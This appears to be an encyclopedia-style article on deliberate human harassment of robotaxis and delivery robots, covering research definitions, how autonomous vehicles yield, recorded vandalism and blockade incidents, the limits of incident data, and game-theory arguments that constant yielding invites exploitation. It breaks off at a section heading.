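# Deliberate Human Harassment of Robots and Autonomous Vehicles

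## What counts as harassment, and why autonomous machines are easy to stop

Harassment of robots and autonomous vehicles is behaviour meant to obstruct, provoke or damage an autonomous machine, or to take advantage of it or the people riding in it. An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle that drives itself. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. Robotaxis are no longer rare in some American cities. Waymo, a Google affiliate, had 3,000 of them in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Smaller robots carry food along pavements or work in shopping malls.

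Harassment excludes accidents and honest confusion. A pedestrian who hesitates at a crossing because the car has no driver to look at is not harassing it. Harassment does not require ill will, so it can include cutting in front of a robotaxi to save five seconds, even if the driver has nothing against the vehicle.

### Three research definitions

Researchers define harassment of robots differently. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015), which is about children who pestered a robot in a shopping mall, defines robot abuse as persistent offensive acts, or physical violence, that stop a robot doing its job or violate its human-like or animal-like nature. The clause about the robot's nature means that insulting a robot with a face counts as abuse even if it doesn't delay the robot, but that clause hardly applies to a car.

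In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) borrowed the word "griefing" from online gaming, where it means harassing other players by using the game's structure or physics in unintended ways. They preferred it to "bullying" because some of the behaviour they had seen on the road was neither violent nor demeaning. They were concerned that anything that delays an AV's journey could be a problem for its developers and customers.

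Peng Liu, a human-factors researcher at Zhejiang University, and his colleagues used the term "bullying" in a 2020 survey of drivers. *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) defines it as any improper or violent behaviour intended to damage other vehicles or impede their operation. The 2020 questionnaire covered eleven acts, including overtaking a slow car on the right. A driver who does that wants a clear road and probably doesn't intend to impede anyone, so the questionnaire includes some acts that don't strictly fit the definition.

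A pedestrian who steps off the kerb once to see whether a robotaxi will brake, then steps back, is griefing, because the trip is delayed by a few seconds. This is not robot abuse, because it is neither persistent nor violent. Whether it is bullying depends on whether the pedestrian meant to delay the car or only to watch it react. A count of griefing will therefore be higher than a count of robot abuse on the same street, and figures from different studies are hard to compare without checking which term the researchers used.

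### Five kinds of act

The acts themselves differ more than the labels do, and a single incident can combine several of them.

Some people test a machine's reactions. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 volunteers walked repeatedly across the path of a very slow self-driving vehicle with a safety passenger aboard. The passenger had to cut the power with the emergency stop three times, and each time the walker said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger.

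Other people take the machine's right of way. In Liu's hypothetical example, an AV has priority at a junction, but a human driver goes anyway and the AV has to stop and let them through. Blocking an AV is cruder, and a traffic cone is enough to do it, as Schneier (2023) noted in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*.

Some people also harass passengers. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reported that people vandalised a Waymo with a rider inside, which in his judgement left the rider helpless and in grave danger. Others damage the vehicle. Stern, in *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle*, reports that police in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo tested its early cars, recorded more than 20 incidents, including thrown rocks and a punctured tyre.

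A driver who takes priority over a robotaxi saves time, but someone who throws a rock at one gains nothing useful. Any explanation of harassment has to account for that difference.

### What an AV does when someone stands in front of it

Suppose a person walks into the lane ahead of a robotaxi and stays there. The vehicle's sensors detect a shape, which the software classifies as a person and tracks.

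Next, the vehicle forecasts the pedestrian's path. The research vehicle that Soni and Fox used makes the simplest forecast available, a straight line along the pedestrian's current heading. Its software calculates where that line crosses the vehicle's planned path and how long the pedestrian and the vehicle will each take to get there. If one will clear the crossing point before the other arrives, the vehicle doesn't need to change its plan. Otherwise, there is a conflict. Commercial systems make more sophisticated forecasts, but either method easily detects a conflict when somebody is standing still in the lane.

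Soni and Fox write that developers commonly program AVs to yield to pedestrians unconditionally for safety. In a conflict with a pedestrian, the vehicle therefore brakes and waits.

While the car waits, its software keeps checking the scene. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) reports that the software resolves the vast majority of such situations alone. If the situation does not clear, the software can send a request to remote assistance, the company staff who advise a vehicle from a distance. The staff member sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to find out how the trouble began. The staff member may then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, though the software can reject this advice.

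Remote helpers can propose a path around a badly placed row of cones. They can do much less about a person standing at the front bumper, because any path they propose leads through or around that person, and if people surround the car, there is no path to propose. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests and do not monitor cars continuously. About 70 of them were on duty worldwide in February 2026, roughly one for every 43 vehicles.

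California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's rules for testing AVs, distinguishes remote assistants, who give a vehicle information, advice or revised goals, from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate it in real time. Most companies confine their staff to advice, but Tesla's staff can take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office drew from the answers of seven companies. Waymo also had a specialist team in the United States that could move a stopped vehicle, which none of its other staff could do, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

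If the trip cannot go on, the vehicle enters what engineers and regulators call a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition covers only crash risk, so a robotaxi stopped in a hostile crowd can meet it even if people are breaking its windows. Vehicles typically reach this condition by pulling off to the side of the road, which a surrounded car cannot do. A roadside crew may eventually have to come and drive it away.

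### What a human driver could do instead

A taxi driver in the same spot could creep forward until the person felt the bumper, reverse sharply, mount the kerb, shout, or get out. Most drivers would do none of these things, but the person in the road moves because they cannot be sure of that. Soni and Fox describe human drivers as trading off a credible threat (a very small risk of collision, or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close) against the time they would lose by yielding. Game theorists call this kind of contest Chicken. Each side would rather the other gave way, and both lose badly if neither does.

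The AV lacks some of these options because they require a human body, and others because the company has ruled them out, though the car could physically do them. For example, Waymo's cars traditionally keep off private driveways. Waymo describes a blocked, narrow street where remote staff guided a car to make extra room for a truck. A rule of unconditional yielding also forbids creeping forward until contact becomes likely.

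An AV can still sound its horn. California's rules list this among the tasks of driving, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's utilities regulator, describes a new feature that lets riders honk. But a horn works partly by hinting at what the driver might do next, and everybody can guess what an AV will do.

Under the California DMV's definition, a passenger has no role in operating the vehicle, so a rider does not take the place of a driver. Waymo tells riders who feel threatened to call 911 and warns them that the car may stay where it is until the police arrive.

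### Delivery robots and the freezing robot problem

A pavement delivery robot follows much the same sequence at walking pace. It detects people, forecasts their movements, looks for a gap and stops if it finds none. It has no passenger to endanger, but it also has no lane or green light, so it seldom has a clear right of way. It is small enough that an adult can tip it over or stand in its way.

Robots of this sort can get stuck even when nobody is hostile. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, described the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planning software rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres, even though a workable path typically exists. One cause is uncertainty about where people will walk. The software allows for several paths each person might take, and in a crowd these possible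 paths together cover the whole floor.

Better forecasting of pedestrians' paths is not enough to keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) relays the argument that a robot with perfect knowledge of every walker's path could still freeze if its software did not model cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, but a robot that treats them as moving obstacles does not account for the gap that would open if it kept going.

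In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues built that expectation into a robot's software. Their model forecasts the paths of the robot and the people nearby jointly, and gives a low probability to any set of paths that brings two of them too close at the same moment. The robot finds the most probable set, takes the next step of its own path, and recalculates. The team tested this software and rival methods in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, completing 488 runs in all. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative software did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre. A human operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which the researchers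 thought had probably influenced the crowd.

The method depends on goodwill, or at least indifference. The diners had no reason to want the robot stuck, but when someone steps in front of a machine on purpose, the gap the software predicts will not open. Writers on traffic have extended the term "freezing robot problem" to cover such behavior. Soni and Fox use it for what happens when pedestrians learn that they can push in front of an AV at any time, and the vehicle makes little or no progress because it yields to each of them in turn. A better model of considerate walkers will not fix this, because the problem comes from what people have learned about the machine.

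### Studying people with a hidden driver

It is hard to test whether people really behave like this, because researchers cannot safely let strangers provoke an experimental AV at normal speed. Soni and Fox limited theirs to 0.2 metres per second. A common solution is the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a machine that appears to be autonomous.

Moore and colleagues fitted a conventional car with fake lidar (the laser sensor that many AVs carry) and decals reading "Driverless Vehicle". The driver wore a car-seat costume and kept control at all times. Interviews and video suggested that pedestrians generally believed the car was driving itself. The researchers used versions of this set-up in five studies across three countries and recorded behaviour that ranged from playful to aggressive.

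Hiding a car's driver under a seat cover lets researchers observe how people on a real street treat a car they believe is driverless. It gives weaker evidence of how people treat a car that always yields, because the hidden driver still uses human judgement to brake, wait and edge forward.

### Three explanations

The oldest of the main explanations is that people learn the machine will always stop, and take the time and space it gives up. Motherboard's *Why Self-Driving Cars Could Be a Dream Come True for Car Thieves* reported an argument by Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, that pedestrians would grow more aggressive in front of AVs because they know the vehicles must stop. A second explanation is that most harassment is curiosity and play, which any strange new object attracts. The third is that people are protesting, and attack the machines because of the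 companies, job losses or surveillance they associate with them.

These explanations can all be true of different people on the same street, but they differ on questions that evidence can answer. Harassment driven by curiosity should fade as the machines become familiar, whereas exploitation should spread as more people learn how to do it. Moore and colleagues thought it unclear how long the behaviour would take to subside. The explanations also differ on whether the offender gains anything, and whether people target particular companies' vehicles or treat all driverless machines alike. If the machines stopped giving way, a driver who wants to save a few seconds might be put off, but it is much less obvious that a bored teenager or an angry protester would be.

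## Recorded attacks, blockades and pranks

The public record of harassment consists mostly of news reports, police statements and remarks by company executives. These sources usually show what happened in a particular incident, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often harassment happens, since hardly anybody films a robot that passes without trouble.

### hitchBOT and a patrol robot

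Reporters still compare new cases with hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that travelled by hitchhiking. It had crossed Canada, Germany and the Netherlands before its American trip in 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). That trip lasted about two weeks. One morning the robot turned up near Elfreth's Alley in Philadelphia with its head off and its arms ripped away, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (2026). HitchBOT wasn't competing with anyone for time or road space, so whoever did it gained neither.

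People repeatedly vandalised a security robot patrolling San Francisco's Mission District, and once smeared it with barbecue sauce, according to TechSpot. Patrol robots are there to watch people, so some of them may have resented this one for a reason that didn't apply to hitchBOT.

### Delivery robots

Delivery robots account for most of the robot cases. They spend the whole day among strangers, and nobody walks beside them.

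Several early incidents took place in Berkeley, where a start-up called Kiwi Campus used knee-high robots to deliver burritos and burgers around the University of California. The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It* (2019) described a courier looking for a robot that students had trapped behind a traffic barrier. No damage was reported, but someone had to retrieve the food. The newspaper also mentioned regular minor abuse by people protesting against intrusive technology. According to The Spoon, Kiwi's co-founder, Felipe Chavez, called the area "a war zone" for robots. The Spoon listed strong anti-technology sentiment and drunk students among the hazards.

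In March 2026, Uber Eats began making deliveries in Philadelphia with robots made by Avride. That month a pedestrian sat on one while it was making a delivery, and somebody else wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. Around midnight on Saturday 28 March, at Juniper and Locust Streets, a person kicked over a robot that had been in the city for 18 days, in view of the security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley. The robots cost about $10,000 each, but The Philadelphia Inquirer did not report a repair cost. Police were not investigating either incident, but confirmed that vandals could face a charge of criminal mischief or a code violation.

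A reporter for The Philadelphia Inquirer later followed one robot through the city centre for an hour. One man patted it and told it he loved it, while a woman called it creepy. Then a large group of schoolchildren surrounded it, shouting "clanker" (a slang insult for robots), and it stopped, much as the mall robot did when children pestered it. A passer-by shooed the children away and the robot carried on. Without the reporter, the episode would probably have left no public record.

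On 14 October 2026, Philadelphia police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for blocking a delivery robot. She had made a habit of standing in front of the robots and intends to do it again, according to *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026). *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) described her protest as peaceful. Arrests are a poor guide to how much harm people do to robots, since this peaceful blockade led to an arrest while a hard kick in the same city led to no investigation.

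Other American cases from roughly the past year were more violent. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) lists a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded and pounded a robot, and a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves knocking over a robot and slamming it on the pavement. Their video drew nearly 2.5 million views under a caption about protecting the world from AI. It is hard to tell from the caption whether the men were protesting, joking or looking for an audience.

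In Britain, two men in Leeds threw a delivery robot into a bush, and vandals in Sheffield covered two robots with graffiti reading "off our streets", according to Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*. Starship Technologies, which made the Sheffield robots, reported the damage to South Yorkshire police.

### Test cars with people inside

The earliest recorded incidents involving vehicles took place in Chandler, and police had logged them by the end of 2018. In addition to throwing rocks and puncturing a tyre, people swerved towards Waymo's vans, and somebody pointed a gun at one. According to Stern, every vehicle had a backup driver. Gizmodo reports that one person threatened a backup driver with a length of plastic pipe and another tried to run a car off the road.

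The Chandler cases can't show how people treat an empty vehicle, because some of the offenders were threatening a person, whom they could probably see through the windscreen. Gizmodo loosely calls the 20 incidents "acts of vandalism", but at least one involved a gun, so the Chandler figure isn't comparable with a later count of damaged cars.

Uber's account from June 2019 is vaguer about events but covers acts that police rarely hear of. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the company's self-driving programme, told a conference in Washington, "We've seen people bully these cars." He described pedestrians making mean-spirited gestures and drivers following too closely or taking the test car's turn at four-way stops. He thought people felt able to be more aggressive because the cars would allow it. His evidence came from the cars' cameras and human operators, so Uber had presumably seen a good deal of this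 behaviour. But Gizmodo's report of the speech gives no count, and without a comparison with how often drivers tailgate each other, it is impossible to say how much of the rudeness had to do with the car being automated.

### Lone attackers and empty robotaxis

The outcomes of such incidents became better documented once robotaxis ran without drivers, because the cars film their surroundings and the police sometimes get the footage.

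At about 10.30 p.m. on 2 March 2024, a Waymo dropped off a passenger on Main Street in Los Angeles, and a 33-year-old man got in and sat in the driver's seat. LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024) states that he tried to put the car into drive but could not work the controls. A Waymo employee told him over the car's communication system to get out, and called the police when he stayed. Officers arrested him for attempted vehicle theft.

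Over three days in June 2024, somebody slashed the tyres of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Tenderloin district. IoT World Today's *17 Self-Driving Taxis Vandalized, Alleged Tire Slasher Charged* reports five incidents on the evening of 24 June, nine more the next day, and three shortly after midnight. Each caused more than $400 of damage, which is enough for a jail sentence under California's penal code. Prosecutors charged a 36-year-old man with 17 counts of vandalism, and he pleaded not guilty. Onboard cameras recorded the incidents, according to OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024).

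The East Hollywood attack took place at about 1.35 p.m. on Saturday 11 July 2026, near Sunset Boulevard and Edgemont Street. A caller told police that a shirtless man was on top of a car, vandalising the windscreen. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reported that a bystander's video showed him pulling devices off the roof of a Waymo. Officers arrested him on suspicion of vandalism. The early report does not give a motive or the cost of the damage, but a robotaxi's sensors are among its most expensive parts, and several sit on the roof within reach of anyone who climbs up.

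### Crowds and fires

Groups have done the worst damage. In February 2024, people set a Waymo car on fire on a crowded street in San Francisco's Chinatown. The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* distinguishes this attack from the "prank-type behavior" that a safety advocate told the newspaper was common.

At about 4 a.m. on 25 January 2025, a crowd at a street takeover, an illegal event in which people occupy a junction, surrounded an empty Waymo that had stopped at a red light in the Beverly Grove district of Los Angeles. They tore off a door, smashed the windows and removed the car's Jaguar emblems, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo vehicle vandalized during street takeover near Beverly Center*, and a truck had to tow the car away. The Los Angeles Times' *Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles’ Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say* (2025)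 reported that officers took a vandalism report and that nobody was hurt. The crowd had gathered before the robotaxi arrived, so the car may have been a convenient target rather than the reason for the gathering.

The most expensive incident took place on Sunday 8 June 2025, when people burned several Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that five cars were burned. 404 Media could not confirm a figure at the time, but described cars with punctured tyres and slogans against the immigration agency painted on their sides. Analysts estimated that each vehicle cost between $150,000 and $200,000, according to Fortune (2025), so five would cost between $750,000 and $1 million. Waymo declined to give a total.

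Fortune said it was unclear whether the protesters had singled out the cars. eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* quotes a Waymo spokesperson who had "no reason to believe" that anyone had targeted the vehicles, some of which had been dropping off passengers nearby. Waymo has an interest in saying so, but the hire scooters that burned in the same protests are some evidence for its view, since people who objected only to driverless cars would have had little reason to burn scooters.

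### Blockades and pranks

Acts that cause no damage are the hardest to find records of. During a test ride through San Francisco's Golden Gate Park in late 2024, a few laughing cyclists held up a Waymo by weaving in and out of its lane. The incident was recorded because the passenger worked for The Washington Post. The San Francisco activists who immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones are better known, largely because they wanted publicity. Some of the people who have blocked or attacked cars with riders inside are also better known, because frightened riders film the incident and call for help.

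In the largest prank, Riley Walz, a San Francisco "tech prankster", got 50 people to order a Waymo at the same time on the same dead-end street. The cars backed up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning (Hong, 2026). Hong's article, *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, appeared in August 2026 but does not give the date of the prank. Hong likens it to a denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overwhelm a website with requests.

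Hong reports no damage to the cars and no arrest, and each participant did something Waymo invites its customers to do. Yet the prank interrupted service until morning, a wider effect than slashing any one tyre could have had. A count of damaged vehicles would leave it out, and anyone counting incidents would have to decide whether it was one event or fifty.

### What anyone has counted

Chandler's log, which covers one suburb over about two years, is the closest this record has to a police total for a whole place. The tyre-slashing charges in San Francisco are almost as numerous, but they concern one defendant over three days. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that Denver police believe one man is behind at least 30 eggings of Waymo cars. Adding these figures together would therefore largely measure the alleged acts of two suspects. A plain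 count of incidents also doesn't show whether one person attacked 30 cars or 30 people attacked one each, which are different problems for a city.

Companies that run delivery robots have released a few rates, but these measure different things, which makes them less useful than they first appear. Wilkins reports that, according to Kiwi's Chavez, about 1,600 of the company's first 80,000 deliveries in Berkeley, or 2%, involved vandalism. Ali Kashani, the chief executive of Serve Robotics, told Semafor (*Robot companies contend with human mischief*, 2026) that such issues arise in less than 1% of 100,000 trips. He also gave Business Insider (2026) a figure of 11 incomplete deliveries out of 10,000, or 0.11%.

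Kiwi's and Serve's figures measure different things, so they don't show that robot abuse has fallen steeply since Berkeley. Kiwi counted acts of vandalism. Serve's 0.11% counts failed deliveries from every cause, including falls and infrastructure problems, so some of those failures don't involve human interference. The figure also leaves out most interference, because a robot that somebody kicks over can still deliver the meal if somebody else stands it up. The Business Times reports that a man in downtown Los Angeles found a robot face down and righted it, then saw another man kicking the same robot three hours later.

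The apparent scale of the problem depends heavily on the measure used. Starship has completed more than nine million deliveries. If people vandalised robots on 2% of those trips, there would have been about 180,000 incidents. If interference were as rare as Serve's failed deliveries, there would have been fewer than 10,000. Neither figure should be taken as an estimate for Starship, whose robots often work in other places.

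A Kiwi courier told The New York Times that he made nearly half of his deliveries entirely on foot or by Segway. If the company included such orders in its delivery totals, the rate per robot trip was higher than 2%.

### Why reports miss so much

Companies differ in which incidents they report to the police. Serve doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous, and its cleaners remove graffiti at night "unless it looks cool", according to Semafor. Starship went to the police over spray paint. Waymo is stricter. *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that after vandals again struck Waymo cars in Los Angeles, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said in October 2025 that the company was working with law enforcement to pursue offenders. Even if every company's machines were attacked equally often, Waymo's would still appear most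 often in police records.

The police can also be poorly informed about major events. After the fires of June 2025, a spokesperson for the Los Angeles police told LAist that the department had no information about the vehicles and had seen them burning on television. In the Phoenix area, officers investigating collisions have repeatedly asked Waymo for video and not received it, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). Waymo generally requires a warrant or court order, citing privacy. That policy is defensible, but it can keep evidence about an offender out of the case file.

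Intent is also hard to judge from police crash records. *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026), from the local news site The Phoenix Focal, analysed four years of records and found that the other driver fled in 43 of 88 crashes. Some of those drivers may have been harassing the car, but the experts the site consulted suggested driver confusion and sudden braking instead. Fleeing in panic after a collision is not harassment either. The 43 cases shouldn't be counted as attacks unless other evidence shows that the driver meant to cause trouble.

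Federal crash data have a similar limit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo describes this requirement as covering any physical contact that causes property damage, injury or death. By that description, a kick that dents a door might qualify, but standing in front of a car for ten minutes or tailgating it without contact would not. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that the agency may receive several reports of the same incident, and that early reports can be incomplete or unverified.

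Viral video has the opposite effect, revealing acts that no company reported. But it favours acts that are fun to watch, and the prospect of an audience may encourage people like the three men in Sacramento to stage them. One event can also appear in the news for years because articles about new attacks tend to list old ones, so a search for coverage repeatedly turns up the same burning cars.

### Are attacks rising faster than fleets?

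Exposure is the number of opportunities for an incident, usually measured in miles or trips. Waymo's has grown very quickly. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, written in early December, put the total at more than 270 million miles and the pace at about 4 million a week. If Waymo kept up that pace after June, the December total was closer to 360 million.

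The fleet has also grown, from 3,000 cars in February 2026 to nearly 4,000 by June, judging by the size of a recall reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

With growth like this, counts should rise even if people's behaviour does not change. In Los Angeles, Waymo drove about 5 million driverless miles in 2024, by its own count, and roughly 62 million over the following 18 months, which is about eight times as many per year. Attacks in the city would have had to become eight times as frequent to keep the rate per mile level. Crashes are a separate measure from attacks, but *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the number involving Waymo cars there tripled while the rate per mile fell.

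A falling rate of attacks per mile would not be wholly reassuring, because an attack often requires a stopped car. The Beverly Grove crowd, for example, attacked one at a red light. Miles are better suited to measuring crashes, since a stationary car seldom causes one. Hours spent in crowded places at night would probably be a better measure of the opportunity for attack, but Waymo's main mileage table gives only miles by city. Delivery robot operators' figures also count a trip across a quiet campus the same as a trip past a row of bars at closing time.

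Nobody can tell from the published data whether attacks are increasing faster than fleets. News reports suggest that the raw number of incidents has likely risen, since there are far more machines in far more cities, but they don't show that the average robotaxi or delivery robot is at greater risk than it was in 2019. Waymo told The Washington Post that harassment during rides was "extremely rare", and Avride told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Philadelphia had not seen "an exceptional level" of vandalism, but neither company gave the newspapers a number that an outsider could check.

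Expansion into new cities also makes the trend harder to interpret. Philadelphia's first delivery-robot incidents came within weeks of the launch, and the Denver eggings began the month Waymo opened there. Even if harassment fades in each city as the novelty wears off, a company that keeps opening in new cities could see its national total rise. Monthly incident logs for each city, using the same definition throughout, would show whether harassment does fade. Waymo could probably compile such logs, since its cars already film the people around them.

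## The view that constant yielding invites exploitation

The oldest explanation of harassment is that people have no reason to wait for a machine that always gives way. This doesn't require ill will. A driver trying to merge or a pedestrian late for work only has to notice that certain cars always stop. People were already making this argument in 2016, when few of them had seen an AV.

### Early predictions

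Researchers at the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear studied how drivers felt about sharing the road with AVs, using a survey of 11,827 people in 11 European countries and six focus groups of eight. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Tennant, Howard and colleagues, 2016) quotes a British participant who said "you're going to mug them right off", expecting that AVs would stop for other drivers, who could then drive round them. The Irish Times' *Aggressive drivers see autonomous cars as easy prey* reports that a self-described combative driver planned to overtake AVs all the time because they would stick to the rules.

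The survey's evidence is less direct. About 25% of respondents admitted to at least sometimes forcing their way into a merging queue. Of those drivers, 64% were in the half of the sample that was more open to AVs. The researchers suggested that combative drivers may see AVs as easier to deal with than other humans. That may be right, but the people most open to AVs were also more optimistic about technology in general, which could also explain the result. TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study* attributed the focus-group remarks to drivers in the survey, which made a few people's comments look like a finding about thousands.

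Dietmar Exler, then chief executive of Mercedes-Benz USA, predicted at a Los Angeles conference in late 2016 that drivers would cut in front of autonomous cars at merges. Mitchell, in *Biggest issue with autonomous vehicles is humans*, reports his reasoning that human drivers refuse to let a queue-jumper in, but a driverless car will stop for anything in its way. "They'll look for the autonomous car and that's where they'll cut in," Exler said. He thought human drivers and AVs would share the road for 20 to 25 years, and he doubted that regulators would allow companies to make the cars more aggressive. Posky, in *Aggressive Human Drivers Will Be Able to Bully Autonomous Cars*, wondered how often an AV would lose its turn at a four-way stop. Uber described drivers doing this to its test cars in 2019.

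Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, focused mainly on pedestrians. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, he imagined people teasing a stopped AV by pretending to step off the kerb. He reasoned that people don't try this with human drivers because there would be repercussions, whereas nobody would accept a driverless car that retaliated. In *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2017, he blamed "bored jerks" for the teasing and predicted that the cars would be "very wimpy drivers" that angered everybody stuck behind them.

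Constant yielding lets Exler's queue-jumper gain a place in the queue, and it makes teasing safe for Brooks's teaser, who gains only amusement. The exploitation view therefore best explains the behavior of people who want time or space, but it may also help explain why people who are merely bored choose an AV to annoy.

### Millard-Ball's crosswalk

The best-known version of the argument comes from Adam Millard-Ball. His paper *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018; first published online in 2016) uses the game of Chicken to analyse who yields at a pedestrian crossing.

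His players are a pedestrian and an approaching vehicle, and each can keep going or give way. The pedestrian wants to cross at once and avoid a wait or a detour, but risks injury or death. The driver wants to save time and doesn't want to hit anyone. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) ranks the outcomes of Chicken from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Applied to a crossing, with the pedestrian's rank first in each pair, they look like this:

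| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Pedestrian walks | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A pedestrian can't be sure that a human driver will stop. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* summarises the argument that most drivers would brake, but any given driver might be drunk, distracted or a sociopath. Being hit is so bad that even a small chance of it is enough to make people wait. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian yields to the human driver and loses, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*.

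If an AV always yields in a game of Chicken with a pedestrian, the pedestrian gets a payoff of 3 for waiting and 4 for walking, and so walks. The AV can't avoid this by refusing to play because, as *Elements of Game Theory* points out, refusing has the same effect as swerving. A good way to win Chicken is to behave like someone who would rather die than lose, but Millard-Ball (2016) writes in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that AVs can't do this.

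Companies have strong reasons to keep their cars yielding to pedestrians. The Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* reported that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles. A company that pays for every collision will want its cars to avoid all contact with pedestrians, including those who step out on purpose.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a similar contest between a cyclist and a car at a zebra crossing. They gave the cyclist a score of −500 for being hit while cycling and +20 for riding across in front of a stopped car. Against an AV, the cyclist always rides and the car always stops. Against a human driver, in the solution where both sides vary their behaviour, the driver keeps going only about 2.7% of the time,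 which is enough to make the cyclist yield about 94% of the time. The percentages depend on scores the researchers chose, but they show that a human driver can deter cyclists with only a little unpredictability.

The researchers also simulated the game a million times and found that collisions became rarer as the share of AVs rose. At least in the model, exploitation can increase while injuries decrease, because people mainly exploit the cars that are sure to stop.

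### When the prediction applies, and what it means for cities

Millard-Ball noted that pedestrians can cross with impunity only if they are visible early enough, and the car is going slowly enough, for it to brake in time. A vehicle's stopping distance is roughly *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time, *μ* the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, reasonable for dry tarmac, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour and about 21 metres from 50. Somebody who steps out 10 metres ahead of the faster car will be hit, however cautious the software is. The argument therefore applies much better to slow city streets than to fast roads.

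Pedestrians also have to know that the car is an AV. Michieli and Badia assume that the cyclist can tell, because AVs will probably look different. If people couldn't tell, they would have to consider that any car might have a human driver, although that would matter less as AVs became the majority.

Under these conditions, Millard-Ball expected pedestrians in dense city centres to cross wherever they liked and cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane. UC Santa Cruz quotes him comparing the passenger's experience to a drive along a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". He also pointed out that AVs might exploit one another by cutting in front of other AVs that are certain to brake.

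Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the three futures in his paper. Pedestrians might take over the city centre, with cars dropping passengers at its edge. Governments might fence off the roads and fine people who cross illegally. Or travellers might decide that a relaxing ride isn't worth the delay, and keep driving themselves to preserve their advantage over pedestrians.

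Millard-Ball partly welcomes the first of these futures. He told UC Santa Cruz that he would like to be able to live without owning a car, and he thinks AVs could make city centres safer and more attractive to walk in. He also noted that American law already gives pedestrians priority at crosswalks, but the authorities almost never enforce it. A pedestrian who walks out at a marked crosswalk because the car is sure to stop is using a legal right that human drivers had made too dangerous to use, not harassing the car. Forcing a car to brake mid-block, where it has priority, is closer to harassment. Both add to the passenger's journey time, so a robotaxi company could easily count lawful crossings as part of its harassment problem.

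### How small a threat would be enough

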